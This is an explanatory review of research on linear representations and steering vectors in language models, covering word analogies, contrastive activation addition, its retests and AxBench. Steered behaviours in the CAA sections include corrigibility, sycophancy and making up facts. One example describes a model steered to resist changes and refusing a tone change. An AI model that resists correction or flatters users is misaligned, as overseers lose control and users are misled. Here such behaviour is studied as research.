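Merullo and colleagues did not exclude the input word from the possible answers, and they report that it typically remained the top-ranked word when the vector had no effect. The right word therefore had to outrank every other word in the vocabulary, including the input word, which makes these percentages much stronger evidence than the same scores on the word2vec test would be.

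The right words ranked higher on average than the share of first places suggests. Measured by average reciprocal rank, capitals rose from about 10th place to about 3rd, and past tenses from about 7th to about 3rd. GloVe vectors showed a similar pattern for inflections, with the right word often ranked just below the input word.

The vector may partly promote city names in general, while the country information already in the activation determines the right one. Some errors fit this explanation, such as *Vienna* for the capital of Armenia. The main comparison, with the unmodified model, can't rule it out. A vector from a different task, or one that promotes cities without regard to capitals, would have been a better control.

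Another experiment tested whether the model needs these networks in ordinary use, which most steering tests do not address. Merullo and colleagues removed 24 feedforward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. On a task about the colours of objects, accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%, when the model had to change the word to upper case, but by only 17% when it could copy the word from the prompt. The later feedforward networks therefore matter for transforming a word, though the experiment doesn't show that they do so by adding the same vector every time.

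The mechanism also has limits. On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the vectors worked well for upper case but only weakly for capital cities and past tenses. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by hand, so a better choice might have helped. In six further tasks, they looked only for the pattern in which the input word rises first and the answer then replaces it. They found no sign of it where several inputs share an answer, as with countries and their languages. They expected the pattern for plurals and count plurals among the successes in the text, but describe those results as "mostly negative" in a figure caption. Plurals were among the easiest questions for word2vec.

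### Vector arithmetic in LLaMA-2

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) repeat the 2013 test most directly, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. They put each word after a short phrase, as in "She travelled to Athens", and recorded the activation at the word's last token in the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model. Then they checked whether *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* was nearest to *Beijing*.

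With unmodified activations, this worked in 47% of cases. Feucht and colleagues suspected that information unrelated to meaning was interfering. An activation for *boat* may encode that a boat is a vehicle, but also that the word starts with *b* and rhymes with *coat*. They separated the two kinds of information using the model's attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. They had previously found that some heads copy a word's meaning and others copy its exact tokens.

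What an attention head carries over from an activation h is the product O V h, where V and O are two of its weight matrices. Feucht and colleagues added up these products for the 80 heads that best copy meaning:

L = Σ O V, and h' = L h

They call L the concept lens. A token lens uses the 80 heads that best copy tokens. The lenses come from the model's weights and a ranking of heads from earlier work, so the researchers did not train them on the analogy questions.

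The concept lens raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. For capitals, this matched the model's accuracy when its prompt included five examples. According to the project page by Feucht and colleagues, the token lens raised accuracy on word forms such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing* from about 30% with unchanged activations to about 80%.

Feucht and colleagues also did not exclude the input words, so their test is stricter than the original in that respect. They mention that wrong answers were often one of the words in the question, which the exclusion rule would have made impossible. But they searched only the words in the same task, which makes the test easier. Their currency task, for example, has 30 countries and so at most 60 possible answers, compared with up to a million in 2013.

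The smaller set of answers matters less than it may seem because it still includes b, here *China*, which was nearly always the strongest competitor when earlier researchers allowed the input words. If we measure nearness by straight-line distance, then, as in the word2vec test, *Beijing* ranks above *China* for offsets of equal length only if the angle between the offsets is below 60 degrees. An accuracy of 80% therefore implies that most of the offsets point in fairly similar directions after the transformation. By comparison, the average angle for inflections in word2vec was about 73 degrees. The set also includes the other capitals, so a general shift from countries to capitals would not be enough to find the right one. This result is the best evidence so far for the parallel offsets that people inferred from the 2013 examples.

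But it applies to particular relations and to transformed activations. Feucht and colleagues compared their lenses with the sum of all the model's attention heads. The chosen heads did better on most of the 14 relations in the Google set, but not on adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. They did not compare the 80 chosen heads with 80 random ones, which would have been a closer control. Accuracy also depends on the layer. The highlighted figures are for favourable layers, for both the transformed and the unchanged activations.

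Some relations can't have parallel offsets. The offset from *possible* to *impossible* is the negative of the offset from *impossible* to *possible*, so the two can be equal only if both are zero. Feucht and colleagues therefore expected opposites to fail. They also got poor results for many tasks in which several words share one answer.

The experiment doesn't test steering, because it puts nothing back into the running model. On the project page, Feucht and colleagues speculate that *Athens* − *Greece*, seen through the concept lens, may be the same vector that Merullo and colleagues found. If so, a direction that can be read would also be one that the model uses, but they do not test this.

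### Circles, spirals and game boards

Other features do not lie along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. This is a problem for word arithmetic because the offset from one day to the next keeps changing direction. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the offset turns by about 51 degrees with each step, so the offsets from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday have a cosine of −0.90. All seven offsets average to zero because they return to the starting point, so the standard recipe for a steering vector would produce no "next day" vector.

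This contradicts the hypothesis if "linear" means that every feature is one direction. But the circle lies in a plane, and a rotation, which is a linear operation, moves each day to the next. Yao and colleagues therefore treat the result as compatible with a version of the hypothesis in which a feature can occupy several dimensions.

Lee and colleagues list other shapes from the literature, including spirals for numbers in addition problems and concentric layers for word positions in a recurrent network. They also describe a 2025 study by Jack Merullo and co-authors, which tested whether a linear formula could turn the activation for one word into the activation for a related one. This test is less strict than requiring a fixed offset, because the formula can also rotate and stretch the vectors. The formula worked for relations whose words often occur together in the training data, such as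 countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives.

The accuracy of a linear probe can depend heavily on the choice of feature. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg (2023) studied a small GPT model trained on lists of Othello moves. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62% to 75% accurate, but accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's.

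The two descriptions contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for the current player's piece and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A piece's colour is then

colour = t × m

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the model stores m along one direction, that direction points towards black on one move and towards white on the next. A linear probe can add t and m but can't multiply them, so it fails on colour even though the information is there.

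### Whether the hypothesis can be refuted

In the Othello result, the rise in probe accuracy from at most 75% to 99% is strong evidence that the redefined feature better describes what the model represents. But if researchers may always redefine a feature after a probe fails, no failure can count against the linear representation hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues make this objection in general terms. The circular representation of days is enough to refute the strong form of the hypothesis. The weak form covers only some features, so a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature isn't one of them. Showing that one feature is linear also provides little evidence that another is, even if both have the same name. For example, Park and colleagues' gender direction concerns pairs such as *king* and *queen*, while other researchers have used "gender" for bias in sentences about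 nurses.

The problem has grown as the hypothesis has become more popular. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. In a smaller set that they classified, nearly 40 papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method, while only two treat it as a statistical hypothesis to test. In one of these two, Zhijin Guo and colleagues (2025) found that embeddings fit attributes such as gender, age and occupation better than they did after the attributes were randomly reassigned. This test follows the same logic as the shuffled-pair control. Lee and colleagues caution that such a test can reject a particular alternative but can't establish that the whole space is linear.

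To replace the general hypothesis, they turn their advice to name the model, layer, feature and dataset into a formal definition. The feature counts as linearly represented if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

average loss of (W h + b) ≤ ε

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, the loss measures the error in predicting the feature, and ε is the largest acceptable average error. Setting ε = 0.05 and using the error rate as the loss makes a claim of linear representation falsifiable. The Othello model meets this threshold for the current player's pieces, with an error of 0.01, but not for black and white pieces, where the best probes had an error of at least 0.25.

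A separate condition covers use. After a stated change to the activations, the model's output must change in the way the feature predicts.

The definition makes claims testable, but it is more permissive than the idea of one direction per concept. Lee and colleagues list days of the week arranged in a circle as a counterexample to linear representation, yet the circle satisfies their own definition. If each row of W contains one day's position on the circle, the largest of the seven numbers in W h always identifies the right day. Claims also need to be tested on new data, because with 4,096 dimensions and 1,000 examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

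Park and colleagues' theorems hold only for the final activation, just before the model computes its next-word probabilities. The researchers state explicitly that they do not address the intermediate layers. The theorems therefore do not cover the results of Turner and colleagues, who steered GPT-2-XL well before its final layer. Lee and colleagues point out that probes and steering usually work best in the middle layers, and they consider the reason an open problem.

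## Contrastive activation addition and its retests

Activation addition makes a steering vector from a single pair of prompts, so incidental wording can strongly affect it. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages over hundreds of pairs. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and tested it on Llama 2 Chat, a family of models Meta trained for conversation. Many later papers cite it under the first author's other surname, Rimsky. Several groups have since repeated the tests with more behaviours and stricter controls.

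### A vector from lettered answers

The method starts from questions with two lettered answers. One question, for example, asks the model whether it consents to speaking in more slang and less formal language, with yes as answer A and no as answer B. It belongs to a set on corrigibility, which here means the willingness to accept changes to one's own goals or programming. Panickssery and colleagues add "A" to the end of one copy of the question and "B" to the end of another, so the two texts differ in a single token. They record the activation at that letter and average the differences over all N questions:

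v = (1/N) Σ_i [h(question i, matching letter) − h(question i, other letter)]

The matching letter is the one whose answer shows the behaviour. During generation, contrastive activation addition adds the scaled steering vector c·v at every position after the user's prompt, whereas Turner and colleagues changed only the first few positions.

Each difference also includes the effect of switching answer letters. Suppose the behaviour contributes d and switching from "B" to "A" contributes ℓ. A question whose matching answer is A then gives d + ℓ, and one whose matching answer is B gives d − ℓ. If ℓ is the same for every question and each letter is the matching answer equally often, ℓ cancels out of the average.

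### The two-letter score

For each of seven behaviours, Panickssery and colleagues tested the vector on 50 new questions in the same format. They describe the scores as the average probability that the model gives to the matching answer. According to Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, this probability is relative to the two letters only:

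score = p(matching letter) / (p(matching letter) + p(other letter))

The score excludes the probability of anything else the model might write. It is 0.67 whether the two letters have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 or 0.02 and 0.01, although in the second case 97% of the probability lies elsewhere. If steering changed the probabilities from 0.45 and 0.45 to 0.02 and 0.01, the score would rise from 0.50 to 0.67 even though the model had become far less likely to give the desired answer.

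Tan and colleagues use the difference between the two letters' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. This difference equals log [p(matching letter) / p(other letter)], or 0.69 in the example, so it leaves out the same information.

Excluding the input words from analogy tests narrowed the choice in a similar way. Both rules remove candidates before scoring, while the claim usually concerns an open choice, such as which word is nearest to the sum or what the model will write. But the analogy rule removed b, which was usually the nearest word. In lettered questions, Tan and colleagues found that A and B consistently had the two highest logits, so scoring only those letters rarely leaves out a more likely answer. This doesn't establish the letters' combined probability. In the example above, A and B could still rank highest if the other 97% were spread over about a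 hundred tokens. That is unlikely when the format calls for a letter, and reporting p(A) + p(B) would rule it out.

The two tests also differ in how a useless vector scores. An analogy program could often find the right plural with no offset at all. In the lettered test, the model's original answer stays available and researchers compare the steered score with the unsteered one, so a vector that does nothing shows no gain. The two-letter score is therefore a much milder shortcut than input-word exclusion.

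Panickssery and colleagues took another shortcut: they chose the layer by trying every one on the same 50 questions they used for the test. This probably made little difference. The best layers were nearly the same for all seven behaviours, and Tan and colleagues, who chose the layer using separate data, also settled on layer 13 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

### The original open-ended tests

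Panickssery and colleagues tested both multiple-choice and open-ended answers. For the open-ended test, they mostly removed the answer options from their questions and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to rate how strongly each reply showed the target behaviour. The stated scale runs from 1 to 10, though some of the averages are below 1.

The table gives results for five behaviours, with the vector subtracted, absent or added at a strength of 1. The two-letter scores come from the 13-billion-parameter model and the ratings from the 7-billion-parameter model, so only the directions of change are comparable.

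| Behaviour | Letters, subtracted | Letters, no vector | Letters, added | Rating, subtracted | Rating, no vector | Rating, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Preferring rewards now | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Making up facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Refusing requests | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
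| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |

The first three behaviours moved as intended in both tests. Refusal moved only in the lettered test. Sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts, rose in free text, but its score in the lettered test fell slightly when the researchers added the vector. At this strength, the tables published by Panickssery and colleagues contain exceptions to two of their claims: that CAA "can consistently steer" the lettered results for all behaviours, and that GPT-4's ratings rose and fell as intended in all seven categories.

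These open-ended results are still better evidence for the steering claim than the lettered ones, because vectors derived from answer letters changed whole replies. Training on letters doesn't always carry over to free text. When Panickssery and colleagues instead fine-tuned the smaller model to choose sycophantic letters, its free-text sycophancy rating fell from 0.58 to 0.00.

They checked some of GPT-4's ratings by hand and reported good agreement. They also tested general knowledge with 570 questions, again with two lettered answers each. The average probability of the right answer was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it, which they considered no significant effect. But guessing between two answers gives 0.50, so a fall from 0.63 to 0.57 would remove nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

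### Questions pushed the wrong way

An average over 50 questions can hide large differences between the questions, so Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each one separately. They used 40 sets of questions and two models, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5 Chat. The sets cover most of the original behaviours, as well as traits such as conscientiousness and an interest in science. For each question, they varied the strength c from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit differences. If the difference rises from −1 at c = −1 to 3 at c = 1, the slope is 2. A negative slope means the vector moves the answer away from the intended behaviour.

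The slopes varied widely within every behaviour, and in several sets nearly half the questions had a negative slope. That alone doesn't show that steering backfires, because a vector with no systematic effect would also push about half the questions the wrong way by chance. But in some sets the slopes formed two separate clusters, and in some of these one cluster lay below zero. The vector had a real effect in those sets, pushing two groups of questions in opposite directions.

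Part of the variation came from the answer format. In many sets, one letter stands for yes and the other for no. Tan and colleagues found that some vectors worked better when the matching answer was B and others when it was A, and that vectors tended to steer better towards yes than towards no. They had balanced letters and words in the training questions, so any constant difference between the letters should have cancelled out. An ordinary preference for one letter can't explain the result either, because it would be present with and without steering, and the slope measures only the change due to steering. Tan and colleagues do not fully explain this bias, and in many sets most of the variation has no known cause.

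The vectors did better in a test with changed prompts. Tan and colleagues made a vector from ordinary prompts and tested it on prompts with an added instruction, for example that the model was or was not very interested in science. Across behaviours and instructions, the slopes in the ordinary and changed settings had a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. A vector that works in one setting therefore usually works in another, though on average less well. The slopes in the ordinary setting also correlated at 0.769 between the two models, so success depends heavily on the behaviour and the questions used for it.

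Transfer tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently in the two settings, but this relationship was weak. If it holds, it is a problem for practical use, because people mostly want steering to produce behaviour that a model does not already show.

Tan and colleagues also relate transfer to the linear representation hypothesis. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch, so success on prompts like the training examples is evidence only for a local direction. A direction that represents a concept throughout the activation space should keep working when the prompt changes. By this standard, their results support the weak form of the hypothesis for some behaviours but not others.

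### Open answers and token probabilities

Tan and colleagues kept the lettered format because earlier work had found that its results broadly agree with those from free text. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) doubted that this was enough. They want evaluations to use open-ended answers, consider the model's probabilities as well as its sampled text, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include an informative baseline such as the unsteered model.

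In one example, the researchers instructed the model to resist changes, added the corrigibility vector, and asked it to authorize a change to a more formal tone. The model chose yes when given lettered answers, but without them it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization". The vector's effect clearly failed to carry over between formats, but the example has one random sample for each format, so it shows only that such failures occur.

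Their second example shows that sampled text can also make steering look worse than it is. The model had to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. The vector was meant to make it prefer immediate rewards, but the steered model wrote that it would wait. However, "latter", the word that led to this answer, and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39, so another sample could easily have chosen the car now. Without steering, none of the ten most likely words favoured having the car now.

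In a larger test, Pres and colleagues took 50 open-ended questions for each of three behaviours and had GPT-4 write one continuation that showed the behaviour and one that did not. They measured how steering the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat changed the likelihood of each continuation. Successful steering should make continuations that show the behaviour more likely and the others less likely. The vector for preferring rewards now made both less likely. The corrigibility vector left the likelihood of corrigible continuations almost unchanged or slightly lowered it. Subtracting the vector for making up facts worked better, mainly by making false continuations less likely.

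Pres and colleagues conclude that CAA is less effective than its inventors reported. Their test is closer to free text than the lettered test, but the steered model still doesn't generate any text. They acknowledge that GPT-4's wording may be unusual for Llama. If so, a vector could make Llama more likely to show the behaviour in its own words while making GPT-4's sentences less likely.

*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2026) tested steering on 13 models from three families as they summarized chats, news articles and scientific papers. Each vector came from 100 pairs of contrasting texts instead of lettered questions. Steering controlled topic, sentiment and reading difficulty, usually without affecting the other measured properties. For the smallest Llama model, average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at a strength of 1, and to 0.79 at 2.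 Above a strength of 2, the summaries contained made-up facts that fit the desired property, and eventually repeated the same words. These results support the claim that steering works on free text at moderate strengths, but they don't establish that vectors made from lettered questions would work as well.

### Geometry that predicts failure

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the activations used to make a vector that could show, before testing, which behaviours would be hard to steer. They used 36 of the lettered sets and the smaller Llama 2 Chat, with 250 questions to make each vector and 500 to test it. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions overall, and on 3% to 50% depending on the set.

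Their first predictor is how well the individual differences agree in direction. Suppose two questions give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1). The average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine of 0.89 with it. If the differences are instead (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine is only 0.45. Vectors from sets with higher agreement had larger effects and shifted answers in the wrong direction on fewer questions.

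Fournier and colleagues had warned that comparing word offsets with their own average inflates the result, but the effect is small with 250 questions, where unrelated directions would have a cosine of only about 0.06 with their average. High agreement shows that the differences have something in common, but this could be the behaviour or some other recurring feature of the answers.

The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates the two groups of activations. Braun and colleagues project every activation onto the line through the two averages and compute

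d' = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group averages on this line and σ₊ and σ₋ are the standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d' is 4. For bell-shaped distributions, only about 2% of each group then lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. With standard deviations of 2, d' is 1 and the share is 31%. Sets with a higher d' were easier to steer.

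Both predictors need only the training activations, so a researcher can reject a poor vector without generating any text. It is less certain what they show about why steering fails. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to a mismatch between a single direction and behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. Scattered differences would fit this explanation, but they would also fit a linear behaviour with poor training questions, a possibility the joint paper mentions.

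In the joint paper, Braun and colleagues made seven vectors for each behaviour from the same questions, with and without an instruction, worked examples or an added answer letter. On average, all seven types worked about equally well, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, so some were almost at right angles. Some of this difference arose because the researchers recorded some activations at the answer letter and others just before it. The result still bears on the identity claim, because two nearly perpendicular vectors can't both be the one direction for corrigibility.

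### Comparison directions in SteerCheck

The usual control for steering is a random vector of the same length, but vectors of equal length may disturb a model by different amounts, because it may be far more sensitive to some directions than others. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), a preprint from August, matched the side effects instead. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities and is zero if nothing changes. For every direction, it adjusted c, without using the behaviour scores, until the average KL divergence on unrelated, neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.11.

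For small changes, the divergence κ and the change in the behaviour score are approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv
change in score ≈ √(2κ) × (v · g) / √(vᵀFv)

F describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each direction, and g is the direction in which the behaviour score rises fastest. Doubling the length of v doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so with κ fixed, only the direction of v matters.

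The main experiment steered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 away from sycophancy at layer 28. The score was again a logit difference between two answers, averaged over 128 questions. The CAA vector raised it by 4.232. Luo and colleagues compared this with three kinds of direction, drawing 320 of each:

- random directions in the whole activation space
- random directions within the eight dimensions along which the activations vary most
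- sign-scrambled directions, which repeat the CAA average after a coin toss for each pair decides whether to reverse its difference

The sign-scrambled directions are the counterpart of the shuffled word pairs.

Luo and colleagues set the p-value threshold at 0.01 before running the test. If k comparison directions do at least as well as the CAA vector, the p-value is (k + 1)/321, corrected for three comparisons.

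| Comparison directions | Effect that 95% stay below | Directions above 4.232 | Corrected p-value | Share with a cosine of at least 0.5 with the CAA vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.349 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 0% |
| Random within eight dimensions | 3.841 | 0 of 320 | 0.0094 | 7.8% |
| Sign-scrambled | 4.115 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 | 25.3% |

The CAA vector beat all 640 random directions but narrowly failed the test against sign-scrambled directions. Four of the sign-scrambled directions beat it, and it would have passed if only two had.

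The second part of the preset test covered the questions on which steering did worst. Luo and colleagues took the seventh-lowest effect among the 128 questions, which was −1.5 for the CAA vector. This was not significantly better than the result for any kind of comparison direction, so the vector failed the test as a whole. They caution that they do not know how often this part of the test would detect a good vector.

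### Why scrambled directions stay aligned

Random signs mainly shorten the average rather than destroy the direction. Suppose 100 pairs each give a difference made of a shared part of length 3 and, at right angles to it, a part of length 4 that points in an unrelated direction each time. In the CAA average, the unrelated parts nearly cancel and the shared part remains.

If the signs are random, 100 pairs typically leave a surplus of about 10 pluses or minuses, so the shared parts, each of length 3, add up to about 30. The unrelated parts add up to about 4 × √100 = 40. The sum has a length of √(30² + 40²) = 50 and a cosine of 30/50 = 0.6, or −0.6, with the shared direction. With 10,000 pairs, the two parts would be 300 and 400, which gives the same cosine, so adding more pairs doesn't bring the sum closer to the shared direction.

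In general, the typical size of this cosine is about

A = √(average of (d_i · u)²) / √(average of |d_i|²)

where d_i is the difference for pair i and u is the CAA direction with length 1. In the example, A is 3/5. In the main experiment it was 0.606, and the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.577, compared with 0.014 for ordinary random directions. The four scrambled directions that beat the CAA vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they were close to being copies of it.

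The scrambled average in the example is only about a sixth as long as the original, but matching the side effects gives it a larger c, which makes up for the shorter length. This severely limits the test. If all pairs had exactly the same difference, every scrambled direction would be the CAA direction or its opposite. About half would tie with the CAA vector, so it would fail the test, even though Braun and colleagues found such agreement between pairs in the behaviours that are easiest to steer.

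Luo and colleagues still count the result as negative. The p-value is valid if either text in each pair was equally likely to be the positive one when there is no real link to the behaviour. But they point out that the scrambled directions do not represent vectors unrelated to the target. The failure therefore isn't good evidence that the CAA vector lacks a specific effect.

Another analysis of the same 960 directions counts more heavily against the identity claim. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 with the CAA vector (an angle of more than 70 degrees) produced 73% of its effect, and those near a right angle produced 29%. Tested alone, many quite different directions would have looked like a working "anti-sycophancy vector." Direction clearly matters, though, because the exact opposite of the CAA vector lowered the score by 3.898. Luo and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the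 main result, and the three kinds of direction differ in more than their cosines, so the percentages are only descriptive.

### French text, opposition and the automatic judge

Luo and colleagues also tried vectors that make a model continue English text in French, because a failure is hard to interpret if no vector can pass the test. The French vectors passed the complete test in both Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 512 test items and 999 directions of each kind. A vector meant to reduce toxic language passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen3.

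In these tests, however, Luo and colleagues scrambled the pairs by reversing exactly eight in every block of 16. In the example above, the shared parts would then cancel completely, leaving the scrambled directions with almost nothing in common with the original. The comparison was therefore probably easier to pass for the French vectors than for the sycophancy vector. The tests assume that either text in a pair could have been the positive one, and Luo and colleagues report that all the passes would be lost if this assumption were slightly wrong.

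Another problem with the sycophancy vector is that it may partly represent saying no. In the pairs that Luo and colleagues used to make it, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". To check, they tested it on 64 science facts, once with a user who had the fact wrong and once with a user who had it right. They used two models, with two measures for each. In all four cases, steering raised the score of the correct answer when the user was wrong, so a test with only mistaken users would have counted all four as successes. But in three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, as one would expect if the vector simply makes the model disagree.

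A free-text test used the same facts. Three people rated 1,368 replies, most of them without disagreement. Only DeepSeek passed. When the user was wrong, steering raised its share of correct replies by 17 percentage points, but by less than 2 in Qwen, where the two-answer score had shown the large effect. Nearly all the replies reached the 64-token limit, so the test provides little evidence about longer answers.

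Luo and colleagues had planned to use another language model, Gemma 3, to judge the much larger set of replies produced with the comparison directions. They first checked it against the human ratings using the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The average over categories was 0.562, well below the required 0.80, so they used its ratings only descriptively. This shows why researchers need to measure a judge's accuracy before relying on it, though it doesn't invalidate GPT-4's ratings in the original CAA paper, where both the judge and the task were different.

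SteerCheck is much narrower than Tan and colleagues' study of 40 behaviours. The comparison with 960 directions covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. On 1,024 new questions, steering again moved the score as intended in Qwen but not in DeepSeek or Gemma, and it did not reliably increase the number of correct choices in any of the three.

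## Steering compared with prompting

The simplest way to change what a chat model writes is to say what you want in the prompt, such as a poem that mentions baseball. This requires no access to the model's activations and no training examples. Turner and colleagues compared activation addition with prompts, but the prompts were weak. Since 2025, researchers have compared steering with full written instructions on hundreds of concepts.

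### What a prompt can test

Prompting is a baseline for steering, as Linzen's nearest-neighbour method, which ignored the offset, was for analogies. If an instruction makes a model write about baseball as often and as fluently as a baseball vector does, the vector's success is no reason to use it.

A successful prompt doesn't weaken the evidence from steering the way that baselines without offsets weakened the evidence from analogies. Researchers had offered the analogy score as evidence of parallel offsets, so any part of the score that a program could get without offsets did not support that claim. In steering, if a baseball vector makes the model write about baseball and a vector built from scrambled labels does not, the direction has an effect, regardless of how well a prompt works.

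A prompt also works by changing the model's activations, at all positions after the instruction. Some of that change may lie along the same direction that a researcher would add by hand, so a prompt could outperform steering by shifting activations along that direction by the right amount at the right positions. If prompting outperforms steering, that is therefore evidence against the claim that steering is a better means of control, but not against the claim that the model represents the concept as a direction.

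### AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with prompting on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter chat versions of Google's Gemma-2, using two layers of each model. For each layer, they drew 500 concepts from a public list. They gave the trained methods up to 144 examples per concept, half of which expressed the concept. They then gave the steered model ten everyday instructions per concept and tried 14 steering strengths. They chose the best strength on five of the instructions and scored the replies to the other five. For the prompt baseline, they had a language model write an instruction to include the concept and put it before the task.

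A language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F), or 0 if any rating is 0

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A fluent reply that leaves out the concept gets 0, and so does gibberish full of topic words. This is a much harder test than choosing between two lettered answers. Because the lowest score above 0 is 1, an average of 0.24, for instance, means that at most 24% of replies were at least passable on all three counts.

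| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | | |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
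| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that take little compute, because LoRA trains only small changes to the weights and LoReFT only small changes to the activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains one direction per concept to both detect and produce that concept. Difference of means is the averaging method used in contrastive activation addition. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. Another language model then describes what each direction, or feature, seems to represent.

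Prompting scored highest in three of the four columns and was 0.003 behind the leader in the fourth. Its score also rose greatly with the larger model, while the score for difference of means barely changed. ReFT-r1 also adds a multiple of one direction, but its average of 0.543 is more than twice the 0.239 for difference of means, so the poor result for difference of means doesn't show that single directions steer poorly in general.

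The training data may have put difference of means at a disadvantage. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the replies that expressed a concept and Gemma wrote the ones that didn't, so the difference between their averages also reflected how the two models' writing differs. This probably explains little of the gap, because difference of means still did poorly in a later evaluation that used a single model to write both kinds of reply.

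The ranking was very different on a separate test of reading. Wu and colleagues used each direction to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not, including texts that used an ambiguous word in another sense. Difference of means had the highest average area under the curve, 0.942, and the linear probe, which was nearly useless for steering, reached 0.940. A classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using activations, reached 0.914. Most of the detection score was therefore available from vocabulary alone, which weakens the support for the reading claim.

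The reliability of the steering scores depends partly on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same judge and judging prompts, describes how Wu and colleagues checked it. Five people each rated 30 steered texts. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's, so the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed among themselves, which was only moderately well. Random disagreement should mostly average out over thousands of replies, but a consistent preference for one method's style would not, and 30 texts per person are too few to rule out such a preference.

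### Relabelled features

The sparse autoencoders were at a disadvantage because a feature could score well only if its automatic description was right, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions were often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced these descriptions with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts. For instance, they labelled a feature "baseball" if it was active in posts tagged "baseball" and seldom in others. They kept the 50 best matches, chose a separate steering strength for each feature, and tested that strength on instructions they had not used to choose it.

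On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, features labelled from several of the forums scored about as high as LoRA does in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and its own score rose with the simpler labels. That rise suggests the comparison with LoRA is uneven, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts, while the features had easier topics and had already been selected. The result on the concept rating alone is more convincing. There, the gap between features and prompts mostly closed, even when Jørgensen and Hansen stopped selecting features by their effect on the output. Features chosen only for the topic they detect therefore often produced that topic when added, which is some evidence that the same direction can both detect a topic and steer toward it.

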